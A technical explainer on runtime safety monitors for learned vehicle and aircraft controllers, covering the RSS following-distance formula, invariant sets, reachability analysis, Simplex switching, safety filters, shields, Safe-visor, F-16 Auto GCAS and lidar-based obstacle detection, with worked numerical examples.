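At 100 km/h, a car would need a gap of 57 m to avoid hitting the car ahead if that car stopped instantly. Most drivers leave less, and they usually avoid a collision because the car ahead also needs distance to stop.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turned this into a rule. They work at Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance technology, and call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For two cars driving in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

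d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)² / (2·a_min) − v_f² / (2·a_max).

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. The symbols are:

- v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a_accel is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- a_min is the least that the rear car will brake afterwards.
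- a_max is the most that the front car will brake.

The first three terms are the stopping distance of a rear car that speeds up until it responds. The last term is the stopping distance of the front car. Take two cars at 100 km/h, with ρ = 0.3 s, a_accel = 2 m/s², a_min = 6 m/s² and a_max = 8 m/s². The rear car needs 75.5 m to stop and the front car 48.2 m, so the minimum gap is 27.3 m, about one second of driving. If the rear car could also rely on braking at 8 m/s², a gap of 10.5 m would be enough.

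Once the gap falls below d_min, the rear car may accelerate at up to a_accel during the response time, and must then brake at a_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof that it never hits the front car uses induction. A collision can only happen after the gap has become unsafe. When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car starts this response, and the formula for d_min ensures that it has enough room even if the front car brakes at a_max to a standstill. Afterwards the gap is safe or the rear car has stopped, and the same argument applies again. With several cars nearby, the rear car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each of them separately and obeys the strictest, which keeps the computation small.

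The proof assumes that the front car will not brake harder than a_max or roll backwards. If it brakes at 10 m/s² when a_max is 8, a rear car that kept the 27.3 m distance and brakes at 6 m/s² hits it at about 39 km/h. A front car that runs into a stationary lorry stops even faster. RSS guarantees only that a car following the rules will not cause an accident, because no car can protect itself against everything the traffic around it might do. An accident in which the driver ahead broke an assumption does not violate this guarantee, even if people are hurt.

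With oncoming traffic, the calculation relies even more on trusting the other driver. For two cars driving towards each other in one lane, the safe gap is the sum of their stopping distances, because both are supposed to brake. At 50 km/h each, with the same response time and acceleration as before and both braking at 6 m/s², that is about 43 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally verifying RSS, states a separate safety theorem for each direction of travel, and in the oncoming case the cars share the responsibility. If the oncoming driver doesn't brake, stopping only makes the collision less severe. *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) treats braking as ineffective against a car that crosses the centre line. Its algorithm steers instead once the TTC falls below 2 seconds.

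Adding steering to RSS shortens the gaps but requires more assumptions. De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020), in *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, prove that cars can follow more closely at high speeds if they may swerve into a free lane or onto the shoulder. The proof assumes that no car brakes and swerves at the same time, and that a car that has moved far enough across does not return to its old lane.

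### Invariant sets

The stopping distance and the RSS gap have the same mathematical structure. A system's *state* is a list of numbers that describes its situation, such as the gap and the speed. A set of states is *controlled invariant* if, from every state in the set, some available action keeps the system in the set. If the set contains no collisions, a system that starts in it and always takes such an action will never collide.

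"At least 10 m from the obstacle" is not an invariant set. A car 11 m away at 50 km/h belongs to it, but no amount of braking at 8 m/s² will keep it there. The right set for a stationary obstacle, leaving out the delay, contains every state in which

gap − v²/(2a) ≥ 0.

The left side is the margin that would remain if the car braked now. While the car brakes at a, the gap shrinks by v metres per second, and so does the braking distance, because the speed is falling. The margin therefore stays constant until the car stops, and a car that starts inside the set stays inside. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the same example with a robot and a wall. The states outside this set but short of the wall are *inevitable collision states*, in which the robot hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it.

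This gives the monitor something to check in every cycle. It calculates where the car would be at the end of the next cycle if the controller accelerated as hard as it could. If that state is still in the set, the controller may go on. Otherwise the monitor brakes. A cycle of 50 milliseconds adds 1.4 m to the required gap at 100 km/h, a small price for not having to know what the controller will do. (A monitor can also use the margin as a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the controller may approach the boundary.)

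In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) require an emergency brake EB to satisfy EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the set of safe states, meaning that braking from any state in S must lead to a state in S. They also list uncertainty about S among the problems of AI systems operating in the open world. For example, the set for the stationary obstacle counts a stopped car as safe, which is true only if nobody drives into it from behind.

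### Reachability analysis

Engineers can derive the invariant set on paper for one car and one obstacle in a straight line, but they need a computer for an aircraft or a car that also steers. The most general method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which works backwards from collisions.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) treats collision avoidance as a game between two players. One controls the vehicle and tries to avoid a collision, while the other controls everything uncertain, such as the wind or another vehicle, and tries to cause one. As a precaution, the game lets the second player take the first player's current move into account. In the paper's example of two aircraft, the states to avoid are those in which the aircraft are less than five miles apart. The analysis finds every earlier state from which the second player can force them that close.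 All other states are safe, and the calculation also produces the manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft safe.

The computation assigns a value V to every state x. V is the smallest gap that will ever occur if both players play as well as possible, so a negative value means that a collision is unavoidable. It proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the range of each variable into steps, which produces a grid of states.
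2. Set V at each grid point to the present gap c(x).
3. For each grid point, find the action u that leads to the best result after a short time step, given the worst disturbance w. Then update the value: V(x) = min{ c(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) }.
4. Repeat the third step until the values stop changing.

In the braking example, V converges to gap − v²/(2a), the margin, for a car approaching the obstacle. For a car braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h, V is +7.9 m with a gap of 20 m and −2.1 m with a gap of 10 m.

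Each variable added to the grid greatly increases the computing time and memory the method needs. With 100 steps per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points. Car following has three variables (the gap and two speeds) and needs a million. A car that can steer needs about six variables: two for position and one each for heading, forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. That makes a trillion points, or four terabytes at four bytes each, and the computer has to update all of them many times. A second moving car adds several more variables. Derajić puts the practical limit at five or six variables, with computing times of seconds to minutes even for small problems. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts it at about five. Each solution is also valid for only one arrangement of obstacles, so a car would need another solution whenever it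 saw something new.

One way around this is to split the system into smaller ones, and Bansal and colleagues report methods that do so without losing accuracy for some systems, including a drone model with ten variables. Considering one obstacle at a time, as RSS does, also keeps the number of variables low. Another approach, which Derajić used for ground robots and drones, is to train a neural network to predict V. One version handled systems with up to 13 variables.

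Learning the boundary brings back the original problem for a safety bag, because the monitor now contains a network that nobody can fully verify. Derajić reduces the risk by having the network learn only a correction, which the program subtracts from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle. The correction can never be negative, so the monitor can't classify a place as safe if the measurements show that it is occupied. But the correction has to account for things like braking distance, so if the network makes it too small, the monitor brakes too late. Derajić notes that good results at sampled states don't guarantee good results at the states in between. A monitor that only brakes in a straight line doesn't need the network.

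### Wrong assumptions

An exact calculation with the wrong deceleration still puts the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose the monitor brakes at the last moment for an assumed deceleration, but the road provides less. The car then hits the obstacle at

impact speed = v·√(1 − actual deceleration / assumed deceleration).

If the road provides half the assumed deceleration, the car hits at 71% of its original speed. Even with a shortfall of 10%, it hits at 32% of its original speed, or 32 km/h if it was travelling at 100 km/h. Small errors matter because a braking car loses much of its speed near the end of the braking distance.

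As Mihalascu points out, the tyres' grip limits emergency braking, and wet roads, snow, ice, worn tyres and steep gradients all lengthen the stopping distance. A 5% downhill slope reduces deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². The monitor usually can't measure the grip in advance, because the limit becomes measurable only when the tyres are close to it. It has to rely on indirect signs such as temperature and rain, or on a cautious fixed value.

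Each second of error in the assumed delay shifts the stopping point by v metres. If the brakes take effect 0.2 seconds later than assumed, a car at 100 km/h needs 5.6 m more than it has and hits the obstacle at 34 km/h. Many models leave out delay and friction. Cleaveland and colleagues, for instance, treat the system's response delay as negligible and set the friction factor to 1. That is reasonable for comparing methods of analysis, but a monitor with the same settings would brake too late on a real road.

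### The cost of assuming the worst

Assuming poor grip, a long delay and reckless drivers is safer, but it requires gaps that are hard to keep in traffic. For RSS, the extreme case is a front car that can stop instantly. The last term of the formula then disappears, and the minimum gap in the example grows from 27.3 m to 75.5 m. If cars are 4.5 m long, a lane at 100 km/h can carry about 3,100 cars an hour with the smaller gap and 1,250 with the larger one. Other drivers would also keep moving into the larger gap, and the car would have to brake each time to restore it.

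Pedestrians make the problem worse. Suppose someone at the kerb could be in front of the car within T seconds of starting to move. To be able to stop in every case, the car may drive no faster than

v = 2a·(T − t).

With a = 8 m/s² and t = 0.3 s, a pedestrian who needs one second limits the car to 40 km/h. If the pedestrian needs only half a second, the limit is 11.5 km/h, and the car would have to slow to that speed for everyone standing near the edge of the pavement. The extreme form of this is known in robotics as the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a dense crowd can't find any forward movement that it can prove is safe.

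A car on a motorway with others in front, behind and on both sides can't escape if they all close in, so a worst-case rule would forbid it from being there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that forbidding such situations "amounts to staying in the parking lot". They want regulation to set the response times and braking rates, with different values for wet or icy roads, because these numbers determine which mistakes by other drivers a car must be able to survive.

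## Taking control away from the learned controller

Once engineers can calculate the last safe moment, they have to decide what the monitor should do then. It can stop the car, switch to another controller, correct the learned controller's command or remove dangerous commands from a list. These interventions differ in how much they restrict the learned controller and in how much additional software engineers have to verify.

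### Emergency stops

The simplest intervention, described so far, is to brake fully when the gap falls to the stopping distance. The monitor uses only the gap and the speed, not the learned controller's commands, so it works the same way with any controller.

*Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) presents such a stop for automated parcel delivery. The monitor uses speed and steering angle to calculate a zone based on the vehicle's braking path, adds a constant margin, and checks the lidar data for obstacles in this zone. It also measures the sharpness of the camera images, because the vehicle may drive only while its cameras provide usable pictures. An obstacle in the zone or a blurred image triggers the brakes.

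Only a human can release the brakes. A safety driver, who may be in a remote control centre, has to select another driving mode. One option is a limited mode, in which the safety driver shares responsibility for the vehicle, and it drives more slowly with a smaller zone. This could help on a narrow street where parked cars would always be inside the full-size zone. Requiring a human keeps the monitor simple, but the operator needs staff on call, and the vehicle stays where it stopped until one of them responds.

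### The Simplex architecture

A fallback controller can keep the system working after an intervention. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) traces the Simplex architecture to engineers who wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software during operation. The architecture consists of an untrusted controller (here the learned one), a simple fallback controller and a monitor that switches between them. In each cycle, the monitor receives the measured state, decides which controller to use and passes on that controller's command unchanged.

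As in the braking calculation, the monitor has to check one cycle ahead. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback controller can still bring the system to safety, and let T be the time between two decisions. The learned controller may stay in control for another cycle only if every state the system could reach within T lies in R.

If the fallback controller brakes for a stationary obstacle, and the car holds its speed until then, the rule is

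gap > v·T + v·t + v²/(2a),

where t is again the brake delay and a the deceleration. With T = 0.1 s, a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m between decisions. On a dry road with a delay of 0.3 seconds, this moves the switching point from 16.2 m to 17.6 m before the obstacle.

The learned controller could also accelerate during that tenth of a second. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, give a rule that allows for this. For a commanded acceleration u, it requires

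2a·(gap − ε) > v² + (u + a)·(u·T² + 2·v·T),

where ε covers errors in the measured positions. If u and ε are zero, dividing by 2a gives the previous rule without the brake delay. A car at 50 km/h that accelerates at 3 m/s² needs about half a metre more. The rule comes with a formal model, which a theorem prover called KeYmaera X can check, of a point that moves along a line and must never reach an obstacle.

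The size of R determines how often the learned controller can drive. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) notes that early Simplex designs used an ellipse-shaped region that was usually much smaller than necessary. Later designers enlarged it with reachability analysis, but in exchange they accepted a fallback controller that only keeps the system safe and can no longer finish the original task.

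### Handing control back

Suppose the monitor brakes at the switching point and returns control as soon as the car is inside R again. If the network still hasn't registered the obstacle, it accelerates and the monitor has to brake again. The car then approaches the obstacle in a series of jerks. Each intervention starts in time to keep the car from hitting the obstacle, but the ride is unpleasant and the jerking confuses the driver behind. In other systems, rapid switching can cause instability even if each controller is stable on its own.

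The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. Nesti and colleagues did this for a pendulum with an instability index, xᵀPx, where x lists the measured angles and speeds and the matrix P describes the shape of the safe region. The index is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. The fallback controller takes over when the index reaches 1 and gives control back when it falls below 0.1. The index grows with the square of the deviation, so 0.1 corresponds to about a third of the distance from balance to the edge.

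Returning control to the learned controller once a distance threshold is met works well if the cause of the takeover was temporary, such as a push. If the network itself made the mistake, it will probably make it again when it gets control back in the same situation. The distance alone doesn't show which case applies. Designers can require a human to approve the return, or leave the fallback controller in charge after a set number of takeovers, but both choices reduce the time the learned controller can be used.

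### Simplex on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two working examples in which the network and the monitor shared a chip but ran in separate virtual machines. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems, divided the processor cores, memory and devices between the virtual machines.

The pendulum was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a freely turning pole upright at the arm's end. A network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation, controlled the motor. The fallback controller calculated its commands by multiplying the deviations in the angles and speeds by fixed numbers. Every two milliseconds, the monitor calculated the instability index and checked that the network was still sending new commands. After a strong push, the network's commands drove the pendulum towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback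 controller, which brought the pole back close to balance, and then let the network resume.

The control program ran every 4 ms, and the longest of 10,000 measured round trips to the network and back took 3.976 ms, which left almost no spare time. Partly for this reason, the monitor checked only the present state, although Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the state one step ahead. They considered the omission acceptable because their estimate of the safe region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also simulated states at the edge of the region while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found none from which the fallback controller failed. These tests are good evidence of safety for this pendulum, but without the prediction the mathematical guarantee no longer strictly applies.

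The second machine was a wheeled rover that had to drive through a corridor about 20 m long with two turns. Its network received three lidar distances (ahead and 45 degrees to each side) and set the speed and the rate of turn. The monitor used the same distances to define three zones:

| Zone | Intervention |
|---|---|
| Outer | Limits the speed to 1.5 m/s |
| Middle | Limits the speed to 1 m/s |
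| Inner | Stops the rover until a human approves a restart |

The researchers set these limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. The monitor ran every 100 ms, the time the lidar needed for a new scan. At its top speed of about 3 m/s, the rover covered 30 cm between decisions.

In one test, the rover headed for a wall at close to top speed, and the zones slowed and stopped it in time. In another, someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, and the monitor triggered a stop within one 100 ms cycle of detecting the box. The researchers then simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, raising their maximum from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The rover began to weave and came closer to the walls, but the monitor limited its speed and it finished the course without a safety stop.

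The researchers made the side zones smaller because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide. They argued that this was safe because the network could never command more than 1 m/s, but the simulated attack broke this assumption. The rover still reached the end, but a single successful run doesn't show that the side zones are large enough for 2 m/s. Neither example measures coverage, which would require testing many dangerous situations and counting the failures.

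### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A safety filter takes the state and the learned controller's command and outputs the safe command closest to the original. If the original command is safe, it passes through unchanged.

A common way to define the permitted commands is a *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary, and for which some available command always satisfies

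dh/dt ≥ −α·h.

The designers choose the positive number α, and the condition lets the margin h shrink at a rate of at most α times its current value. With α = 1 per second, the system can use up at most 63% of its margin in one second, and the margin never becomes negative. This works only if the region is controlled invariant, like the sets in the braking calculation.

In each cycle, the filter solves a minimisation problem:

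minimise (u − u_L)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where u_L is the learned controller's command and u the command that the filter sends on.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, h can be the margin gap − v²/(2a), leaving out the brake delay. If the car accelerates at u, the gap shrinks by v metres per second and the braking distance grows by v·u/a, so

dh/dt = −v − v·u/a.

Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

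u ≤ a·(α·h/v − 1).

With only one command to choose, the minimisation is easy. The filter sends on u_L or this limit, whichever is lower. At 50 km/h, with a = 8 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Gap | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| 40 m | 8.1 m/s² |
| 30 m | 2.3 m/s² |
| 25 m | −0.5 m/s² |
| 20 m | −3.4 m/s² |
| 15 m | −6.3 m/s² |
| 12.1 m | −8.0 m/s² |

At 40 m, the acceleration limit is higher than almost any car could reach. If the network commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² at 25 m, the filter makes the car brake gently instead. If the network is already braking at 2 m/s², the filter changes nothing. At the boundary, the filter allows only full braking. A larger α delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. With α = 5 per second, the filter wouldn't require braking at this speed until the gap was below 15 m.

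The filter needs no separate rule for handing control back, because the limit rises smoothly as the margin grows. If the network kept commanding more speed, the filter would let the car creep right up to the obstacle, so designers subtract a standstill distance of a metre or two from the gap. The calculation assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously. A filter that works in steps of 0.1 seconds needs the extra distance from the Simplex rule.

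If the car can also steer, u becomes a list of commands, and every obstacle adds another inequality. The minimisation is then usually a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. But the inequalities can conflict, for example when an obstacle ahead requires hard braking and a lorry close behind rules it out. The designers have to prove that a permitted command always exists, or specify which inequality the filter should violate first. Finding a suitable h is also difficult, because there is no general method for systems with many variables.

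### Shields

A shield works with a fixed set of actions. It receives the state and the learned controller's chosen action, and uses a model to decide whether that action is safe. If it isn't, the shield replaces it with a safe one.

Suppose the menu for the car contains four accelerations and T is 0.1 seconds. The rule from Hunt and colleagues, without measurement error or brake delay, gives the gap that each action requires at 50 km/h:

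| Action | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 13.8 m |
| Hold the speed | 13.4 m |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 12.7 m |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 12.1 m |

With a gap of 13 m, the shield removes the first two actions and leaves moderate and full braking. The values are close together because each action lasts only a tenth of a second before the shield checks again.

Hunt and colleagues replace a rejected action with a random safe one, which suits a system still exploring during training. A car on the road would need a more sensible choice, such as the safe action closest to the rejected one. To prove that every state stays safe, they assume that the system starts in a safe state and always has a safe action available, that the models of the surroundings and of the controller's possible behaviour are correct, and that the measured positions are accurate to within ε. The positions come from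 a neural network that detects objects in images, so the last assumption depends on a component they haven't verified. They describe absolute safety with untrusted perception as "epistemologically challenging".

### Safe-visor and the probability of a violation

The guarantees so far assume that disturbances have a known maximum. In many models, random noise has no maximum, so every state carries some risk and no boundary can be perfectly safe. Zhong and colleagues therefore limit the probability that the system breaks a safety rule within a fixed period. The designers choose the limit, η.

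The Safe-visor architecture has a *safety advisor*, a fallback controller, and a *supervisor*, which decides whether to accept each command from the learned controller. Before operation, a computer divides the possible states into a grid. For each cell, working backwards from the end of the period, it calculates which action makes a violation least likely and how likely a violation still is. The advisor looks up its actions in the resulting table.

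During operation, the supervisor first checks that the grid model would still follow the real system closely enough if it accepted the learned controller's command. Then it estimates the risk for the whole period. Leaving out the error of the grid model, the estimate is

E = 1 − (p₁·p₂·…·p_k)·(1 − V).

Each p is the probability that an earlier step would pass without a violation, given the state and command at that step. V is the probability of a later violation if the supervisor accepts the proposed command now and the advisor makes every decision after that. The supervisor accepts the command if E is at most η, and otherwise uses the advisor's command.

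This works like a budget. Suppose η is 0.001 and the earlier p values multiply to 0.9996. The supervisor accepts a command with V = 0.0005, which gives E = 0.0009, but rejects one with V = 0.0007, which gives E = 0.0011. The rejected command might have been acceptable earlier, before the learned controller had used part of the budget.

Zhong and colleagues simulated an electric motor that had to keep its current and speed within set limits for seven minutes, with η = 0.001. A neural network, trained by reinforcement learning to follow a target speed, violated the limits in all 100,000 runs on its own. For part of each run the target was just inside the permitted range, so small errors were probably enough to cause a violation. With Safe-visor there were no violations, and the supervisor accepted 84.73% of the network's commands. Each decision took 0.38 ms on average, while the motor needed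 a command every 20 ms.

In a second simulation, one car followed another, and a controller that chose the rear car's acceleration at random stood in for the untrusted one. Alone, it met the safety requirement in 55.87% of the runs. With Safe-visor, violations stayed within the permitted 10%, but the supervisor accepted only 27.27% of the random controller's commands. A safety bag can therefore limit violations even when the untrusted controller is useless, but the fallback controller then issues most of the commands.

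The motor's limit is far too loose for a car. A probability of 0.001 per seven minutes permits about one violation every 117 hours. Topan, Anand and colleagues write in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* that developers of autonomous vehicles need to demonstrate a failure rate of about one in 10 million to 100 million hours. To meet the stricter figure, η for seven minutes would have to be about one in a billion. Safe-visor could use such a value in principle, but the result would mean little unless the noise model correctly described disturbances that occur once in a billion runs.

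### Comparing the interventions

| Intervention | Guarantee, if the model is right | Model required | Computation during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | The car stops before the obstacle | Stopping distance | A short formula |
| Simplex | The fallback controller can always recover | The system's behaviour under the fallback controller | A check of the next possible states, plus the fallback controller |
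| Safety filter | The margin never becomes negative | The effect of every command on the margin | A small minimisation |
| Shield | A safe action is always available | The effect of each action on the menu | One check per action |
| Safe-visor | The probability of a violation stays below η | The system's behaviour and the probabilities of disturbances | Table look-ups and sums over the grid |

Safe-visor also needs a large calculation in advance, and this calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does in reachability analysis. A Simplex monitor or a filter may need a similar calculation to find its region, unless a formula already describes that region, as one does for braking in a straight line.

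A filter or a shield generally interferes less than an emergency stop, but the monitor then has to receive and interpret every command. This ties the monitor more closely to the learned controller, and engineers have to show that delayed or corrupted commands can't disable the protection.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them.

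The system uses the aircraft's position, speed and attitude to predict the path of an automatic recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g. If this path comes too close to the terrain on a digital map, the system starts the recovery. The switching rule is the same as in Simplex, with the pilot as the untrusted controller. The system only has to check whether the recovery would still succeed, so it doesn't have to work out what the pilot intends.

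By a rough calculation, a 5 g pull-up at 250 m/s bends the flight path into a curve with a radius of about 1.6 km. From a 45-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 470 m before it is level, plus about 180 m for every second it needs to roll upright first. An earlier recovery would be safer, but it would interrupt pilots who fly low on purpose. Air Combat Command requires that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Defence Blog reports that pilots can also override it.

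The Air Force began installing the system in its F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Popular Science describes two later cases over Nevada, about six months apart, in which the pilots had passed out. The published totals differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest F-16 count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also credits the technology with saving three F-22s, which would bring the total to 15 aircraft.

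These rescues are the best evidence in this section that an automatic takeover works outside the laboratory. They can't be used to calculate the system's coverage, because a count of rescues leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this type. A car's monitor has a harder task, because it has to detect other vehicles and pedestrians as they appear, whereas mountains don't move and can be located with a stored map. The F-16 also has a pilot who can resume flying after the recovery, once conscious again if necessary.

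### Runtime assurance in aviation

ASTM F3269 is a standard practice for aircraft with functions that are too complex for conventional certification. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened it to aircraft systems in general in 2021. It describes an arrangement very similar to Simplex:

- The *complex function* is the untrusted part, which may contain machine learning.
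- An *input manager* checks the data and passes it to the other parts.
- A *safety monitor* determines whether the aircraft is about to leave its permitted limits.
- One or more *recovery functions* can bring it back.
- A *switch* gives control to the complex function or to a recovery function.

Developers assure everything except the complex function to the level that the hazard requires. This gives an applicant and an aviation authority a common structure for the safety argument, but the limits themselves depend on the aircraft and its mission. For a drone near an airport, for example, engineers still have to calculate how far it could drift during a recovery in strong wind.

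Aniculaesei and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Costello and Xu for naval aviation. An input monitor processes the aircraft's current and projected states. If the safety monitor detects that the aircraft will leave the space in which it may act autonomously, the monitor switches the guidance to deterministic behaviour.

### NVIDIA's two driving stacks

The driving software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA has a fallback that can do much more than brake. NVIDIA, which supplies the software as DRIVE AV, describes it as an end-to-end AI stack for normal driving with a classical safety stack running in parallel. A driving stack is all the software from the sensor data to the steering and brakes, and "end-to-end" means that a single trained system covers all of it. The CLA's system is Level 2, so a human driver must supervise it at all times and is the final safeguard.

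NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the arrangement in a January 2026 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). The AI stack is based on a model called Alpamayo, and Huang said nobody could know it was perfectly safe without driving it forever. A "policy and safety evaluator" therefore decides whether Alpamayo can handle the situation with high confidence. If not, control goes to the classical stack, which Huang called a "simpler, safer guardrail system".

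NVIDIA's other descriptions don't explain how the evaluator measures confidence, what threshold it uses, how often it switches or when Alpamayo gets control back. A diagram in a product brief by NVIDIA (2025) includes safety guardrails and a component labelled "Anomalies and Uncertainty", and the car follows either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". In June 2026, NVIDIA wrote that rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, provide guardrails for AI models. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo.

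Those details matter because confidence and distance are different kinds of trigger. A Simplex monitor switches when the car approaches the edge of the safe region, however confident the network is. An evaluator that relies on confidence can switch much earlier, for instance at the entrance to a confusing junction, which gives the fallback more time. But it could also leave the network in control when it is confident and wrong. The emergency brake or the driver may still catch some of these mistakes.

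The second stack lets the car keep driving when the first can't handle a situation, instead of stopping in its lane. But it takes far more work to verify than a brake, whose safety requirement fits into one inequality. A stack that drives has to find the lane, recognise traffic lights, predict other drivers and plan a route through them, and there is no complete specification to verify it against. Huang said that the classical stack took six or seven years to build. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the whole project with Mercedes took several thousand people at least five years.

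A "classical" stack may still use machine learning. NVIDIA states in its safety report that its driving software runs more than 20 neural networks at once, alongside conventional algorithms. If the CLA's classical stack uses such networks to recognise the car's surroundings, part of the fallback is as hard to verify as the system it is supposed to replace. Huang described the classical stack as fully traceable. Traceability helps engineers find out why the stack made a decision, but it doesn't prove that the stack perceived the road correctly.

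A second driving stack also takes more effort to test than an emergency brake. Testers can collect the brake's 3,000 successful stops by repeating similar runs on a track. The second stack's 3,000 successes would have to come from a representative sample of the situations in which the first stack fails, including junctions, roadworks and lane markings that testers did not think to include on the track.

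## How the monitor detects a hazard

An engineer can check a brake rule by hand, but the rule needs the distance to the obstacle, and in open traffic the system must first detect that obstacle. In the emergency braking system that Cleaveland and colleagues analysed, the rule compares two numbers with fixed thresholds, but only after a neural network called YOLO has detected the obstacle in a camera image. If the network misses the obstacle, the car doesn't brake.

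To filter out errors, the system counts an obstacle as detected when the network finds it in at least two of the last three images. Suppose the network misses it in one image out of ten. If the misses were independent, this two-of-three vote would fail in only 2.8% of cases. But consecutive images show almost the same view in the same weather, so misses tend to occur together. If the network always misses the obstacle in all three images or in none, the vote fails in 10% of cases, as often as a single image does.

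*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) explains why a backup controller alone doesn't protect a car from perception errors. The Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller and a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits. Both can rely on instruments that measure speed and altitude directly. In a car, interpreting the sensor data is more complicated and error-prone than controlling the vehicle. Developers use machine learning to interpret the data because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels are pedestrians. A backup controller that relies on the same perception system as the main controller is exposed to the same errors.

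### Detecting solid objects with lidar

A monitor that only has to prevent collisions can work without distinguishing a lorry from a cow. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument formally. A car avoids collisions by staying out of the space that obstacles occupy, and that space is the same whatever the obstacles are. The monitor therefore needs only the distance to each obstacle and a line on the road that the car must not cross. Underestimating the distance makes the car brake unnecessarily, but overestimating it may cause a crash, so the overestimate needs a strict upper limit.

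Bansal and colleagues also looked at four fatal crashes with published investigation reports. In three, the automated system failed to detect a truck, a white semi-trailer or a crash barrier's impact cushion. In the fourth, the system changed its classification of a pedestrian and then ignored the person. A monitor that detects solid objects without classifying them addresses all four failures.

The monitor uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A lidar on the roof sends out beams at fixed angles, one above the other. On a flat road, neighbouring beams hit points that lie along a horizontal line. On the back of a lorry, the points lie above one another. The algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which has to hit the road, and works upwards. When the angle of the line between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees, it classifies the higher point as part of an obstacle.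 The algorithm analysed about 170,000 points in 40 milliseconds on one processor core.

Because this is geometry, Bansal and colleagues could prove which objects the algorithm detects. Two beams on an upright surface are always enough. The beams spread out with distance, so the smallest detectable height rises roughly in a straight line:

y ≥ k·x + b,

where y is the object's height, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. One of the sensors in the paper is 2.18 m above the ground and has 64 beams spread over 20 degrees. If the beams were evenly spaced, two would always hit an object 10 cm tall at 8.5 m, or one 30 cm tall at 27 m. With a brake delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car can stop within those distances from about 34 km/h and 67 km/h. The smallest object that the monitor has to detect therefore sets a speed limit.

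The proof also shows what the monitor can miss:

- Objects that are too low for their distance, such as a plank lying on the road.
- Surfaces that rise by less than 10 degrees, which the algorithm treats as road.
- Narrow objects and thin sheets seen edge-on. At 75 m, an object has to be about 17 cm wide.
- Surfaces that absorb the laser light, reflect it away from the sensor or let it through.
- Objects hidden by fog, smoke, dust or rain. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze reduces the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

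If haze reduces a range of 75 m to 7.5 m, the car can drive at about 32 km/h. In dense fog the range is 75 cm, and the car has to stay stopped. The monitor also needs a way to measure visibility, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other methods. Radar works much better in fog, but it measures direction less precisely, so a stopped car can be confused with a bridge or a manhole cover.

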